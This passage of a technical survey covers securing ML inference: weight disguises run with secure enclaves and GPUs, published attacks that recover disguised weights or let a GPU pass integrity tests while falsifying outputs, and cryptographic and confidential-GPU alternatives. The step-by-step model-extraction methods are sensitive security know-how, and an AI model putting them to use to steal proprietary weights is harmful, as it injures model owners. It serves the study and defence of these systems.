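| ArrowCloak | Scaled columns, each plus a multiple of one secret vector, in a secret order | Secrecy | Computes one dot product per input, then subtracts, reorders and rescales |

ShadowNet's mask is dense, so the enclave would need a lot of computation to work out the mask's effect. The GPU does part of that work, which gives it information about the mask.

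### Matching columns to a public model

A column of weights has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Shuffling the columns changes neither, and scaling them changes only their lengths. Fine-tuning a public model usually changes the directions very little, because the new model still relies on most of what the public one learned. An attacker can therefore download the public model and match each of its columns to the disguised column that points in nearly the same direction.

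Suppose the public model's columns were (2.1, 3.9) and (0.9, 3.1), and fine-tuning changed them to (2, 4) and (1, 3). The owner scales the new columns by 3 and 2 and swaps them, so the GPU receives (2, 6) and (6, 12). With two numbers per column, the direction is the ratio of the second to the first. The public ratios are 1.9 and 3.4 and the disguised ones are 3 and 2, so the attacker can see that the columns have changed places.

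Real columns are much easier to tell apart. Most columns in BERT-base, a small text model, have 768 numbers, and two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Wang and colleagues used this observation to build an attack called ArrowMatch, which pairs each disguised column with the closest public one and rescales the disguised column to the public column's length. The attack then trains the resulting model on labelled answers amounting to less than 1% of the original training data. They tested five disguises on four transformers, including BERT, GPT-2 and an image classifier, with seven datasets. The stolen copies were on average 1.67 times as accurate as copies made with black-box access, compared with 1.70 times when the weights had no protection.

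Of the eight earlier schemes reviewed, only GroupCover changes the columns' directions. It divides the columns into groups and mixes each group with a secret matrix, but undoing the mixing requires the enclave to do a sizeable fraction of the original multiplication's computation. It also groups similar columns together, so a public model may help an attacker guess the groups.

A model trained from scratch would be safe from direct matching, though not from attacks that exploit only the protocol.

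### ArrowCloak and its shared direction

ArrowCloak changes the columns' directions before shuffling them. The enclave forms a secret vector *v*, a random weighted sum of all the columns of *W*. Each column *wᵢ* then becomes

*pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*,

where *pᵢ* and *qᵢ* are secret numbers for that column. To correct the GPU's answers for an input *x*, the enclave computes the dot product of *x* and *v* once and uses the result for every column.

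With this defense, ArrowMatch did only about 10% better than an attack on a model running entirely in the enclave. On a machine with SGX, ArrowCloak was 2.83 times as fast as the enclave alone.

LoRO also hides directions, using a mask of somewhat higher rank. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, stolen copies reached 0.94 times the black-box accuracy, compared with at least 3.37 times for earlier designs. Inference with LoRO took 1.49 times as long as without protection, and running everything in the enclave took 112 times as long.

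In August 2026, Liu and colleagues broke ArrowCloak with an attack called ArrowRevelio. The attack relies on every column's mask being a multiple of the same vector. If that vector affected only the third number in each column, an attacker could ignore the third numbers and compare the rest. The same method works for a vector in any other direction, once the attacker knows that direction.

The direction of *v* is easy to find because *v* is a sum of many columns and so is usually much longer than any one of them. The masks therefore make the disguised columns vary most in that direction. Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, found it to within 0.032 degrees in every protected layer of the three models that Liu and colleagues measured.

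The attacker removes this direction from both the public and the disguised columns and matches what is left. For each matched pair, the attacker estimates *pᵢ* and the size of the mask, and undoes both. The recovered weights keep most of the changes from private fine-tuning because they are computed from the disguised columns rather than the public ones. The attack uses no queries or training data, but it needs the exact public model that the owner started from. On BERT-base it took 11.5 seconds.

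| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Original's score | Stolen copy's score | Agreement between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, photographs (CIFAR-100) | 99.95% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 94.4% |
| BERT-base, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 91.6% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| GPT-2, sentiment of film reviews | 100% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 97.9% |
| ViT, outlining regions in medical images | 99.92% | 89.6% | 87.6% | 98.4% |

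The attack also matched all the columns in two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1. The evidence that these copies work as well as the originals is weaker. Given the same prompts, the copy trained on emoji drew the same main subjects as the original, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed.

Wang and colleagues had argued that breaking ArrowCloak was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret from many linear equations that contain small random errors. Many modern encryption schemes rely on LWE being hard. Proving the claim would have required showing that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE, but Wang and colleagues only rewrote ArrowCloak's own equation in the notation of LWE, which does not establish that the equation is hard to solve. LWE also requires uniformly random coefficients that are independent of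 the errors, whereas ArrowCloak derives both from the same model.

Wang and colleagues had checked that the differences between the private and public weights looked like suitable errors. Liu and colleagues found that all 73 protected layers of BERT passed these checks, yet the attack still matched every column.

One fix is to use more secret directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT and estimated the enclave's extra work as a share of the work of running all the protected layers in the enclave.

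| Number of secret directions | Enclave's extra work | Columns matched correctly | Stolen copy agrees with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 100% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 12.5% | 100% | 95.5% |
| 128 | 25% | 100% | 90.0% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 74.4% |
| 512 | 100% | 99.98% | 48.1% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48% agreement is no better than guessing. But by then the enclave does as much arithmetic as it would without a GPU.

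### Masks and test inputs from a small stored set

A similar weakness appears when an enclave reduces the work of masking its intermediate values. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues showed how to exploit it in a system modelled on TransLinkGuard.

Most of TransLinkGuard's shuffling cancels out without the enclave's help. If the input arrives as (5, 3) instead of (3, 5), and the rows of *W* are swapped to match, the product is still (26, 18). Before the last feed-forward matrix of each layer, the enclave masks the input and then puts it into a secret order. An attacker who learned that order could undo the disguise.

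The enclave can store ten masks with their unblinding factors and add them up in random proportions, instead of computing a new factor for every mask. For LLaMA-3-8B, this cut the multiplications per layer from 58.7 million to 184,320 and the time from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds.

As with Carnival's public vectors, the resulting masks all lie in the small space that the stored ones span, which here has ten dimensions. Suppose, for example, there is one stored mask, which is (2, 3, 1) after shuffling. The attacker first gives the enclave zeros and gets back a multiple of the mask, such as (8, 12, 4), which reveals the proportions 2 : 3 : 1. The attacker then sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (10, 15, 6). The first two numbers fit a mask of (10, 15, 5), so the extra 1 is in third place, which shows that the enclave moves the first input number there. Repeating this for every position reveals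 the whole order.

With ten stored masks, the attacker needs slightly more than ten queries to learn the space, then one more query for each position. Saini and colleagues timed the attack with a single-threaded program.

| Model | Positions to recover | Time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 6.2 minutes |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 14.3 minutes |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 25.4 minutes |
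| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 100.7 minutes |

Attacking all 32 layers of the 8B model would take a little over three hours. The reconstructed model scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens a second instead of 18. Unlike ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio, the attack does not need a public model.

The attack requires the attacker to feed false values to the enclave, whereas many of these designs assume a customer who follows the protocol. Saini and colleagues also attacked their own simulation of TransLinkGuard, which used stored masks. They argue that the design needs stored masks to run large models, but their attack does not break a version with fresh masks.

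Fresh masks would restore security, but they would also bring back the original amount of computation. Storing more masks would not avoid this, because covering the whole space would require at least 14,336 of them, and combining about 3,200 already takes as much work as generating a fresh mask.

Soter and TSQP instead use stored vectors to check that the GPU computes correctly. The enclave stores ten inputs and their correct outputs. It mixes the inputs in random proportions to make a test input, hides it among the real ones, and compares the GPU's output with the same mixture of stored outputs. This works only if the GPU can't distinguish test inputs from real ones.

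The tests are combinations of stored inputs, so they all lie in the same ten-dimensional space, and real inputs almost never do. If the only stored input were (1, 2, 3), for example, every test would be a multiple of it. To find the space, the attacker records two separate collections of inputs and finds the directions common to both. The GPU can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else.

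The attack always worked in simulation once the attacker had collected enough inputs, but those inputs were drawn at random from a normal distribution. Real intermediate values tend to have some directions in common, which could make the tests harder to separate. Freivalds' check avoids the attack because its secret vector never leaves the enclave.

### Combining the disguises

If each disguise fails alone, a designer might hope that a combination would hold. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, which Hanyi Zhou and colleagues at Tsinghua University published in September 2026, examines this possibility. They consider permutations, scaling, low-rank masks and sparse masks, which change only a few weights. They prove that any affordable combination of the four, in any order, is equivalent to

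(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π,

where *S* is a sparse mask and *L* a low-rank one. The proof consists of rules for rearranging the steps. For example, shuffling and then scaling has the same effect as scaling by reordered numbers and then shuffling. An attack on this one formula is therefore an attack on the whole family.

The Collapse attack exploits the fact that several designs change the secret transformation from time to time, which lets an attacker collect differently disguised versions of the same weights. Suppose the attacker takes 32 columns from each of two versions, and each version has its own mask of rank two. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, all 64 together span only 36 dimensions, 32 for the columns and 4 for the masks. Each column without a match adds one more dimension. By swapping columns and tracking the number of dimensions, the attacker can align the two versions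 without knowing either secret order. Comparing four aligned versions then reveals the low-rank masks. The attacker removes the rest of the disguise using a public model and a small amount of labelled data.

Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT, an image classifier and two Qwen language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Averaged over ten combinations of model and task, the stolen copies were correct between 90.0% and 90.6% of the time, whether the disguise was NNSplitter's, LoRO's, TSQP's, TransLinkGuard's, ArrowCloak's or all four types at once. An attacker with the actual weights reached 91.1%, and one with black-box access reached 62.5%. The tests covered the disguises of the weight matrices, not complete systems. They still cast doubt on LoRO's good results, which came from weaker attacks. They also mean that changing the secrets more often can make a model easier to steal.

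### Mixing columns together

Under every disguise in that formula, each exposed column is based on one original column. Zhou and colleagues propose mixing the columns so that each exposed column combines two originals, and doing the same to the rows. The mixing matrices and their inverses have few non-zero entries, so the enclave can undo the mixing with little computation.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the correction is exact, but not that the disguise is secure, and they say explicitly that they do not claim general security. Against Collapse, stolen copies were on average no more accurate than black-box copies. Individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times the black-box accuracy, so the attacker still gained in some cases. Zhou and colleagues did not test a version of the attack adapted to the new disguise, and ArrowCloak looked just as strong until somebody designed an attack for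 it.

The prototype's speed is also a concern. One BERT layer took 903 milliseconds for 768 tokens, about the same as with ArrowCloak. The GPU accounted for only 5 milliseconds, and moving data and correcting answers took most of the rest. The layer's weight matrices need about 5.4 billion multiplications for 768 tokens, which a well-written program on a single modern CPU core could probably do in less time than the prototype took.

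*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) also mixes columns, using Householder matrices. A Householder matrix reflects vectors, so applying it twice restores the original vector. In the running example, the matrix with rows (0.28, −0.96) and (−0.96, −0.28) replaces each column of *W* with a combination of both columns. The GPU then returns (−10, −30), and the enclave applies the same matrix again to get (26, 18).

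*SLIM* adds random permutations and lets the transformed values pass through several disguised layers in a row, so data has to return to the enclave less often. It was up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier disguises. Its abstract cites experiments to support its claim of strong security but doesn't name a mathematical problem that an attacker would have to solve. Reflections and permutations both preserve lengths and angles, which may be a weakness. For example, the original rows (2, 1) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 11, and so do the disguised rows. If the full scheme preserves such relationships, an attacker could compare them with those in a public model.

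### STIP: shuffling with or without an enclave

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *STIP* (2026), use permutations to disguise a model that runs in the cloud. They assume three parties: a developer who owns the model, a cloud company that runs it, and users with private data. The developer shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix and gives the result to the cloud. Users receive the secret orders for the input and output, but not those for the layers in between. A user's device looks up the list of numbers for each token, shuffles the list and sends it to the cloud. The cloud runs the model as usual and returns shuffled scores, which the device puts back in order. Yuan and colleagues prove that the answers match the original model's, apart from tiny rounding differences.

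STIP's basic design does not use an enclave. An optional version runs four small steps inside an enclave, in case the cloud company also gains access to a user's secrets, and this slowed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by 9.4%. STIP has also run in production for three months on a proprietary model of the same size, processing more than 100 million tokens at about 105 milliseconds each, 12% slower than the unprotected service. Yuan and colleagues describe the production hardware as ordinary A100 servers and do not mention an enclave, so shuffling alone probably accounts for the 12% slowdown.

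They also report no privacy incidents, but this is weak evidence, because a cloud company that secretly decoded users' prompts would leave no trace for users to report.

Decoding them looks feasible with a table lookup, as for *SpliTEE*'s unmasked inputs. Shuffling a list does not change which numbers are in it. If a token's list is (0.3, −1.2, 0.7), the cloud might receive (0.7, 0.3, −1.2), and sorting either one gives (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). An attacker would only have to sort the entries in the model's table of tokens before comparing. Every user's device has this table, and Yuan and colleagues do not consider it sensitive. They do discuss a cloud company that signs up as a user, and suggest giving different users different secret orders. That would not prevent the lookup, which works for any order. (Models such as GPT-2 add numbers for each token's position first, so the attacker would have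 to try the possible positions too.)

Their formal privacy result bounds the statistical correlation between the original and shuffled numbers. A low correlation doesn't rule out a lookup, because the same numbers in a random order can be almost uncorrelated with the originals.

The version with an enclave multiplies each token's list by a fresh random number. Yuan and colleagues tried to learn the transformation from examples by fitting a simple linear model, which quickly defeated shuffling alone but made no progress against the version with random multipliers. However, an attacker who has the table, or the similar table of a public model, could divide each list by its Euclidean length before comparing. That removes the random number, because shuffling does not change this length.

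## Comparison with purely cryptographic private inference

Masks and weight disguises both depend on a secure enclave, but cryptography can protect a computation without one. Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it cannot read, secure multiparty computation divides the data among several servers, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer is correct. In 2018 all of these were hundreds or thousands of times slower than an enclave. Proofs now require much less computation, but hiding a prompt by cryptography alone is still very slow.

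### Computing on encrypted numbers

With homomorphic encryption, the user encrypts the input, the server computes on the ciphertext, and only the user can decrypt the result. In a toy version, the secret key is 7 and all arithmetic is modulo 10,000. To encrypt a number *m*, the user draws a random *a* and a small error *e*, and sends *a* together with *b* = 7*a* + 100*m* + *e*. To decrypt, the user computes *b* − 7*a*, divides by 100 and rounds.

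The table encrypts the input from the earlier examples, (3, 5), and applies the first column of *W*, which is (2, 4).

| Step | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| User encrypts 3, with error 2 | 1,234 | 8,940 |
| User encrypts 5, with error 1 | 2,051 | 4,858 |
| Server adds 2 times the first row and 4 times the second | 672 | 7,312 |

Decrypting gives 7,312 − 7·672 = 2,608, or 26.08, which rounds to the correct 26. The errors make the key hard to find (this is the learning-with-errors problem), but they grow with every operation and eventually become too large for rounding to recover the correct answer.

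Real schemes replace these single numbers with very long polynomials. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, packs 32,768 numbers into polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a modulus of 1,763 bits. One such ciphertext can take up 29 MB, compared with 66 KB for the same numbers in 16-bit format.

A linear layer with known weights needs only additions and multiplications by known numbers. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is harder, because decrypting the product involves the square of the secret key, and the server needs extra keys to bring the result back to its original form. *MOAI* (2026) reports timings for the text classifier BERT. In each layer, the query, key and value projections take 226 million multiplications, 18 times as many as the 12.6 million for the attention scores. The scores still took 8.55 seconds on a GPU, against 10.2 for the projections,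 because both factors of the scores are encrypted.

The server cannot test whether an encrypted number is negative, so it replaces each non-linear function with a polynomial that approximates it. Evaluating the polynomial takes many multiplications in a row, and *Cachemir*'s settings allow 13 before the server has to deal with the errors. The server then performs bootstrapping, which runs the decryption procedure on the ciphertext while everything stays encrypted and produces a fresh ciphertext of the same number. One pass through BERT-Base takes 997 bootstraps in *Cerium* (2025), which runs encrypted models on several GPUs.

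Purely cryptographic inference also needs extra memory. *AEGIS* (2026), another multi-GPU system, has to store the encrypted intermediate values, the extra keys and a specially encoded copy of the weights. Encoding the weights beforehand cut the time for one BERT projection by 24%, but the encoded copy takes up more memory.

### Dividing the data among servers

In secure multiparty computation, the user splits the input into random shares and gives one to each server. Modulo 101, the input (3, 5) could become (63, 82) and (41, 24). Each server multiplies its share by *W*. The results, (50, 6) and (77, 12), add up to the correct output, (26, 18).

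These numbers match the worked example of *Slalom*'s masking. The GPU received (63, 82) and returned (50, 6). The enclave's mask was (60, 77), and the other share, (41, 24), is the negative of that mask. The negative of the unblinding factor is (77, 12). *Slalom*'s masking is therefore two-party secret sharing in which the enclave is one of the parties and does its multiplication before the input arrives. Tramèr and Boneh rejected encryption for this step because running the layer in the enclave would have been faster than outsourcing it in encrypted form.

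Shares are ordinary integers, so GPUs can process them efficiently. CryptGPU (Tan, Knott and colleagues, 2021) does this with three servers and splits 64-bit integers into 16-bit pieces. The products of these pieces, like those in *Slalom*, fit exactly in double-precision floating point.

An enclave helps most with non-linear functions. It holds both shares of a value *x*, so it can add them and compare the sum with zero. Two servers with one share each cannot do that without revealing *x* to each other. One solution is function secret sharing, in which a dealer prepares a random mask *r* and gives each server a key. The servers reveal *x* + *r* to each other, and each evaluates its own key at that value. The two results are shares of the function's value at *x*, and *x* stays hidden from both servers.

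The keys can be used only once, like unblinding factors, but they are much larger. For one 128-token input to BERT-large, *FuseFSS* (2026) needs about 37 GB of keys. *Slalom*'s masking would need less than 1 GB for 128 tokens of Llama-3-8B, a model more than 20 times the size of BERT-large.

The servers also exchange about 2.4 GB for that one input, which takes roughly six seconds at 400 MB a second, the speed *FuseFSS* assumes for a wide-area network. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes a large part of the overhead of multiparty computation to communication.

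### Proving that an answer is correct

A zero-knowledge proof protects integrity and can keep the weights secret from the user, but it does not hide the user's input from the server. The server first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer.

For a linear layer, the proof starts from the same idea as Freivalds' check. A user without the weights cannot multiply them by the random vector as an enclave can, so many systems use the sumcheck protocol. The server makes a claim about a long sum of products, and each round uses a new random number to reduce it to a claim about a sum half as long. A sum of 4,096 products shrinks to a single product in 12 rounds. The server then proves that the last value is consistent with its commitment.

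Non-linear functions usually require lookups, in which the server proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table. This is slow for attention. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) timed proofs for 512 tokens on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, which took 41 to 59 seconds in total. Softmax took 56 to 64% of that time, and the matrix products with the weights took 4.1 to 6.0 seconds.

The volume of data is another problem. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover for language models that, for a 16,384-token text and a model with 32 billion parameters, has to commit to about 600 billion intermediate values and needs about 700 billion lookups.

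A proof also requires a function with exactly one correct output for each input, which floating-point arithmetic does not give. Solberg therefore converts the whole model to integers, including softmax and the random choice of the next token. The conversion reduces accuracy somewhat. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's top token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. The proof covers the integer model, so a provider would also have to use that model to serve users.

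### Who has to be trusted

| Approach | What it protects | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Homomorphic encryption | The input | The mathematics; a separate method must catch wrong answers |
| Multiparty computation | The input, and the weights if they are also shared | Servers that do not pool their shares and, in many designs, that follow the protocol |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Integrity, and the weights against the user | The mathematics for integrity; the server for privacy |
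| Enclave with a masked and checked GPU | The input and integrity | The TEE's maker and the TEE's resistance to physical attack |
| Whole network in a TEE | The input, integrity and the weights | The TEE's maker and the TEE's resistance to physical attack |

All of these also rely on correct software, including the user's own.

A broken TEE can expose old data as well as new. Someone who recorded *Slalom*'s masked messages and later extracted the seed could regenerate every mask and read all the inputs. The risk is practical, since attacks such as TEE.fail extract secrets by tapping a server's memory. With homomorphic encryption, the server never has the key. Multiparty computation can be designed to stay secure when one server is completely compromised, but if two servers secretly combined their shares, the answers would show no sign of it.

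### The gap in 2018

Tramèr and Boneh compared their enclave with two cryptographic systems. One of them, Gazelle, hid the input by using homomorphic encryption for linear layers and garbled circuits, which encrypt a function gate by gate, for the other layers. Gazelle took 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic to classify one image with an eight-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The enclave classified 450 images a second with the same network, about 1,600 times Gazelle's rate.

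SafetyNets proved that answers were correct but did not hide the input, and it supported only simple non-linear functions such as squaring. On a four-layer speech network, it processed about 13 inputs a second on a notebook's CPU, while the enclave processed over 3,500, about 270 times as many. The two ran on different machines, but the hardware difference was far too small to explain this gap.

### Transformers in 2025 and 2026

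Cryptographic systems can now run transformers. The systems in the table have different goals and run different models on different hardware, so their times cannot be used to rank them.

| System | Goal | Model and length | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cerium* (homomorphic) | Hide the input | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | One Nvidia B200 | 28.3 s |
| *Cerium* (homomorphic) | Hide the input | BERT-Base, 128 tokens | Eight B200s | 8.8 s |
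| *FuseFSS* (two servers) | Hide the input | BERT-large, 128 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000s | 3.0 s, plus 2.5 s to make the keys |
| Solberg (proof) | Integrity | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s |
| FlashProve (proof) | Integrity and secret weights | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters, 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 58.8 s |

*MOAI* took 2.36 minutes per input for BERT on a GPU, averaged over 256 inputs, so *Cerium* is a large improvement. But without encryption, BERT-Base took 0.005 seconds on one GPU, so encryption made it about 5,700 times slower on the same number of GPUs.

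The gap between cryptography and an enclave is smaller, because enclaves are slow too. In the TwinShield tests, an SGX enclave took 1.3 seconds alone to run a BERT classifier on 128 tokens, and 0.2 seconds with an untrusted GPU. *Cerium* took more than 20 times as long as the enclave alone, even though it ran on a far more powerful chip. *FuseFSS* came within a small factor of the enclave's time with a model that may have been larger, but its two servers must not collude and each input needs new keys.

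*Cerium* has run the prefill phase of Llama3-8B on a 128-token prompt, and *Cachemir* keeps an encrypted KV cache so that a model of that size can generate text. In ordinary use, prompts and answers are often much longer than 128 tokens.

### Proofs for language models

zkLLM, published in 2024, proved inference for models with up to 13 billion parameters. For Llama-2-7B it took 388 seconds to make a proof and 2.4 seconds to check it, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). That paper's own method is far faster. The server commits to its intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds and reveals a small selection, which the user checks in 12.4 milliseconds. In exchange, the user has to assume that a different computation would produce noticeably different values.

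Chen and colleagues compared zkLLM with VeriAttn, their system for checking a GPU's attention results in a TEE. On LLaMA3-8B, zkLLM took about 100 times as long, both to process the prompt and to produce each token.

*DiFR* (2025) cites a more pessimistic projection, in which zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model, at 803 seconds per token. This assumes a separate proof for every token, but later tokens do not affect earlier ones in these models, so a server can finish the answer and then prove a single pass over the whole text. The projection adds 23 days for commitments, but a commitment to fixed weights can serve many proofs.

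Solberg's proofs cover a whole answer in this way, including the sampling of each token and the decision to stop. Per parameter and token, they are 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM's. If both this ratio and the one from Chen and colleagues held on the same hardware, a proof would take only a few times as long as VeriAttn and would not need a TEE. This is a rough extrapolation, and the two proof systems do not offer the same protection. Solberg's proofs reveal enough about the weights to expose a secret model after about 20,000 proofs, so they suit open models. The proof for 4,096 tokens is also large, at 135 MiB, and takes one CPU core 19 seconds to check.

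FlashProve hides the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by FlashProve's developers, describes a user who cannot tell whether a routing service has secretly substituted a cheaper model. FlashProve's proofs are about 19 MB each. By default, a proof checks only the one token that follows a 1,024-token text, and it does not check random sampling.

Solberg's system takes 41 to 50 times as long to make a proof as to compute the same tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. At public GPU prices, Solberg's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. An auditor could afford that for a sample of requests, as could a customer for a few important ones, but it is a lot to add to every request.

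Users can check the output of an open model with less computation. In *Maverick*, the user's computer takes the place of *Slalom*'s enclave. Merbaum and colleagues ran the same 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model that FlashProve uses, and a laptop received 7 to 15 checked tokens a second. FlashProve took 58.8 seconds to prove one token and about 21 seconds to verify the proof. But *Maverick* can't hide the weights, and its user needs a large store of precomputed data, whereas anyone can check a FlashProve proof later.

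Chrapek and colleagues concluded in 2025 that TEEs were the only practical way to protect language model inference. The figures still support that conclusion for private prompts, but the 2026 proofs are a practical alternative when only integrity is needed and a delay of a minute or more is acceptable.

### Adding a small TEE to a cryptographic protocol

A TEE can also run only the steps that are least efficient under cryptography. In STAMP, by Pengzhi Huang and colleagues (2022), three servers hold shares of the data and compute the linear layers on ordinary processors. A small security chip in each server, comparable to those that store keys in laptops, computes the non-linear functions, which avoids long exchanges between the servers. A simple chip should be easier to secure than a server CPU, but it handles unmasked intermediate values, so an attacker who breaks it can read them.

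Otak (Nawaz and colleagues, 2020) uses trusted hardware only for preparation. Two servers run the network on shares, using a form of function secret sharing. TEEs act as the dealer, generating the keys, and never process the user's input. Someone who stole the keys from a broken TEE would still need the messages that the servers exchange, but either server sees those messages. Otak therefore spreads the dealer's work over TEEs from different manufacturers, so breaking one product is not enough.

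*Maverick*'s privacy mode uses cryptography to address *Slalom*'s main problem, the work of preparing masks. Like Carnival, it builds each mask from public vectors. Merbaum and colleagues confirm that Carnival's masks leak linear combinations of the input. They avoid this leak by using more vectors than the input has numbers and adding up a small secret selection of them with random multipliers. The security relies on a variant of learning parity with noise (LPN), a well-studied problem related to learning with errors. The variant makes such sums look random.

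For a layer with 16,384 inputs and outputs, the trusted side took 7.3 milliseconds to do its share of the work, including masking and checking, compared with 135 milliseconds to do the whole multiplication on its own. Unlike *Slalom*'s unblinding factors, one stored table works for any number of masks, but the table is larger than the weights.

Every matrix product still requires a round trip, so Merbaum and colleagues recommend this mode for a trusted GPU that sends work to untrusted ones in the same data centre. They compared it with MOSAIC, a system for the same setting that also hides the weights and relies on assumptions from both learning with errors and LPN. On Qwen2.5-72B, *Maverick* generated tokens 10 to 12 times as fast with one untrusted GPU as MOSAIC did with three. The comparison leaves out the time *Maverick* spent preparing masks in advance, while MOSAIC made its masks during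 the request. MOSAIC also adds noise to its results and does not check them.

In both systems, the trusted GPU processes the prompt and computes attention on unencrypted data. If its protection failed, an attacker could read the prompt directly, no matter how strongly the data sent to the other GPUs was encrypted.

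## Running the whole inference stack in a confidential VM

A confidential GPU can receive the full prompt and weights, so it can run an entire model without masks, disguised weights or conversion to integers. Whole-stack protection, or lift and shift, means moving existing inference software almost unchanged into a confidential VM with such a GPU attached. The customer must then trust the GPU's maker as well as the CPU's. In published tests, this setup reduced throughput by about 1% to 40%, and software settings explain much of that range.

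Researchers proposed GPUs with their own protection before any manufacturer sold one. Graviton (2018) changed the part of the GPU that receives commands, and HIX (2019) changed the connection between the CPU and its devices. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reports that Graviton's designers could test it only by emulation because NVIDIA's hardware is proprietary, and that HIX did not protect against hardware attacks on GPU memory or the PCIe link. NVIDIA built the first commercial version into its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300.

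### One request from start to finish

The inference software and the GPU's driver must run in a confidential VM protected by Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP. The steps below come mainly from NVIDIA's own description, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), with details that Gu and colleagues worked out for the H100.

1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU starts only firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature, and a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers.
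2. The operator starts the VM and assigns the GPU to it. The driver in the VM and the firmware on the GPU perform a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which gives both sides a secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute. From this secret they derive separate keys for each type and direction of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
3. The GPU signs a report with hashes of its firmware and configuration. Software in the VM checks the signature against NVIDIA's certificates, asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published values. Programs can run on the GPU only after this check succeeds.
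4. The user checks the attestation reports of both the VM and the GPU, then sends the prompt over an encrypted channel that ends inside the VM.
5. The VM decrypts the prompt and splits it into tokens. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the tokens and places them in a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that the host can also read. The GPU copies them from there, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into its protected memory.
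6. The GPU runs the model on unencrypted numbers. The weights and the KV cache stay in its memory.
7. The GPU encrypts each new token and returns it through a bounce buffer. The VM decrypts it and sends the text to the user over the encrypted channel.
8. When the VM shuts down, the GPU deletes its keys and wipes its memory.

Steps 5 and 7 use the AES-GCM cipher, which hides the contents of each message and detects changes to it. Both sides also count the messages and use the count in the encryption, so decryption fails if an attacker resends an old message.

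Very little data crosses the link while the model generates text. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reports that the GPU returns about 512 bytes of tokens per step with 128 requests running at once. By contrast, a *Slalom*-style split of Llama-3-8B moves about 2.4 million numbers for every token of every request.

### What the hardware encrypts and what it only isolates

| Location of the data | Hopper | Blackwell |
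|---|---|---|
| The VM's memory | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted by the CPU |
| PCIe link between CPU and GPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | The same, or direct hardware encryption with a compatible CPU |
| GPU memory | Isolated by a firewall, not encrypted | Isolated by a firewall |
| NVLink connections between GPUs | Not encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPUs per confidential VM | One, or all eight in a server | One, two, four or eight |

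The GPU's memory chips are in the same package as its processor, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the connection between them. Gu and colleagues note that this would carry a high risk of destroying the chip. Chrapek and colleagues state that Blackwell's B100 also encrypts its memory. However, NVIDIA's white paper does not present this as a change from Hopper, and Yin and Wang describe the memory as firewalled rather than encrypted.

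NVLink carries data between the GPUs in a server, which matters for models too large for one GPU. On Hopper, a customer who wants several GPUs in one confidential VM has to take all eight, and the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Blackwell allows smaller groups. On a server with eight B300s, Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs at the same time with two GPUs each, and neither VM could see the other's GPUs. They measured 510 GB a second between two GPUs in the same VM, about 45 times the speed of the encrypted link to the CPU.

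The customer still can't verify everything in a multi-GPU system. A program on the host, Fabric Manager, sets the routes that NVLink traffic takes through the server's switches. Attestation covers neither this program nor the routes, so the customer has to trust the operator for both.

Blackwell also supports a standard called TDISP, which lets an approved device read a VM's private memory directly. This would remove the need to copy data through bounce buffers. The CPU has to support TDISP too, and the Blackwell benchmarks published in mid-2026 still used bounce buffers.

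### Measured losses

Four groups have each compared a GPU in ordinary mode with the same GPU in confidential mode. Chrapek and colleagues, who had support from Intel, rented H100s on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured an inference service on Google's cloud for Mozilla. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) is by Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai. Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, which develops software for confidential VMs.

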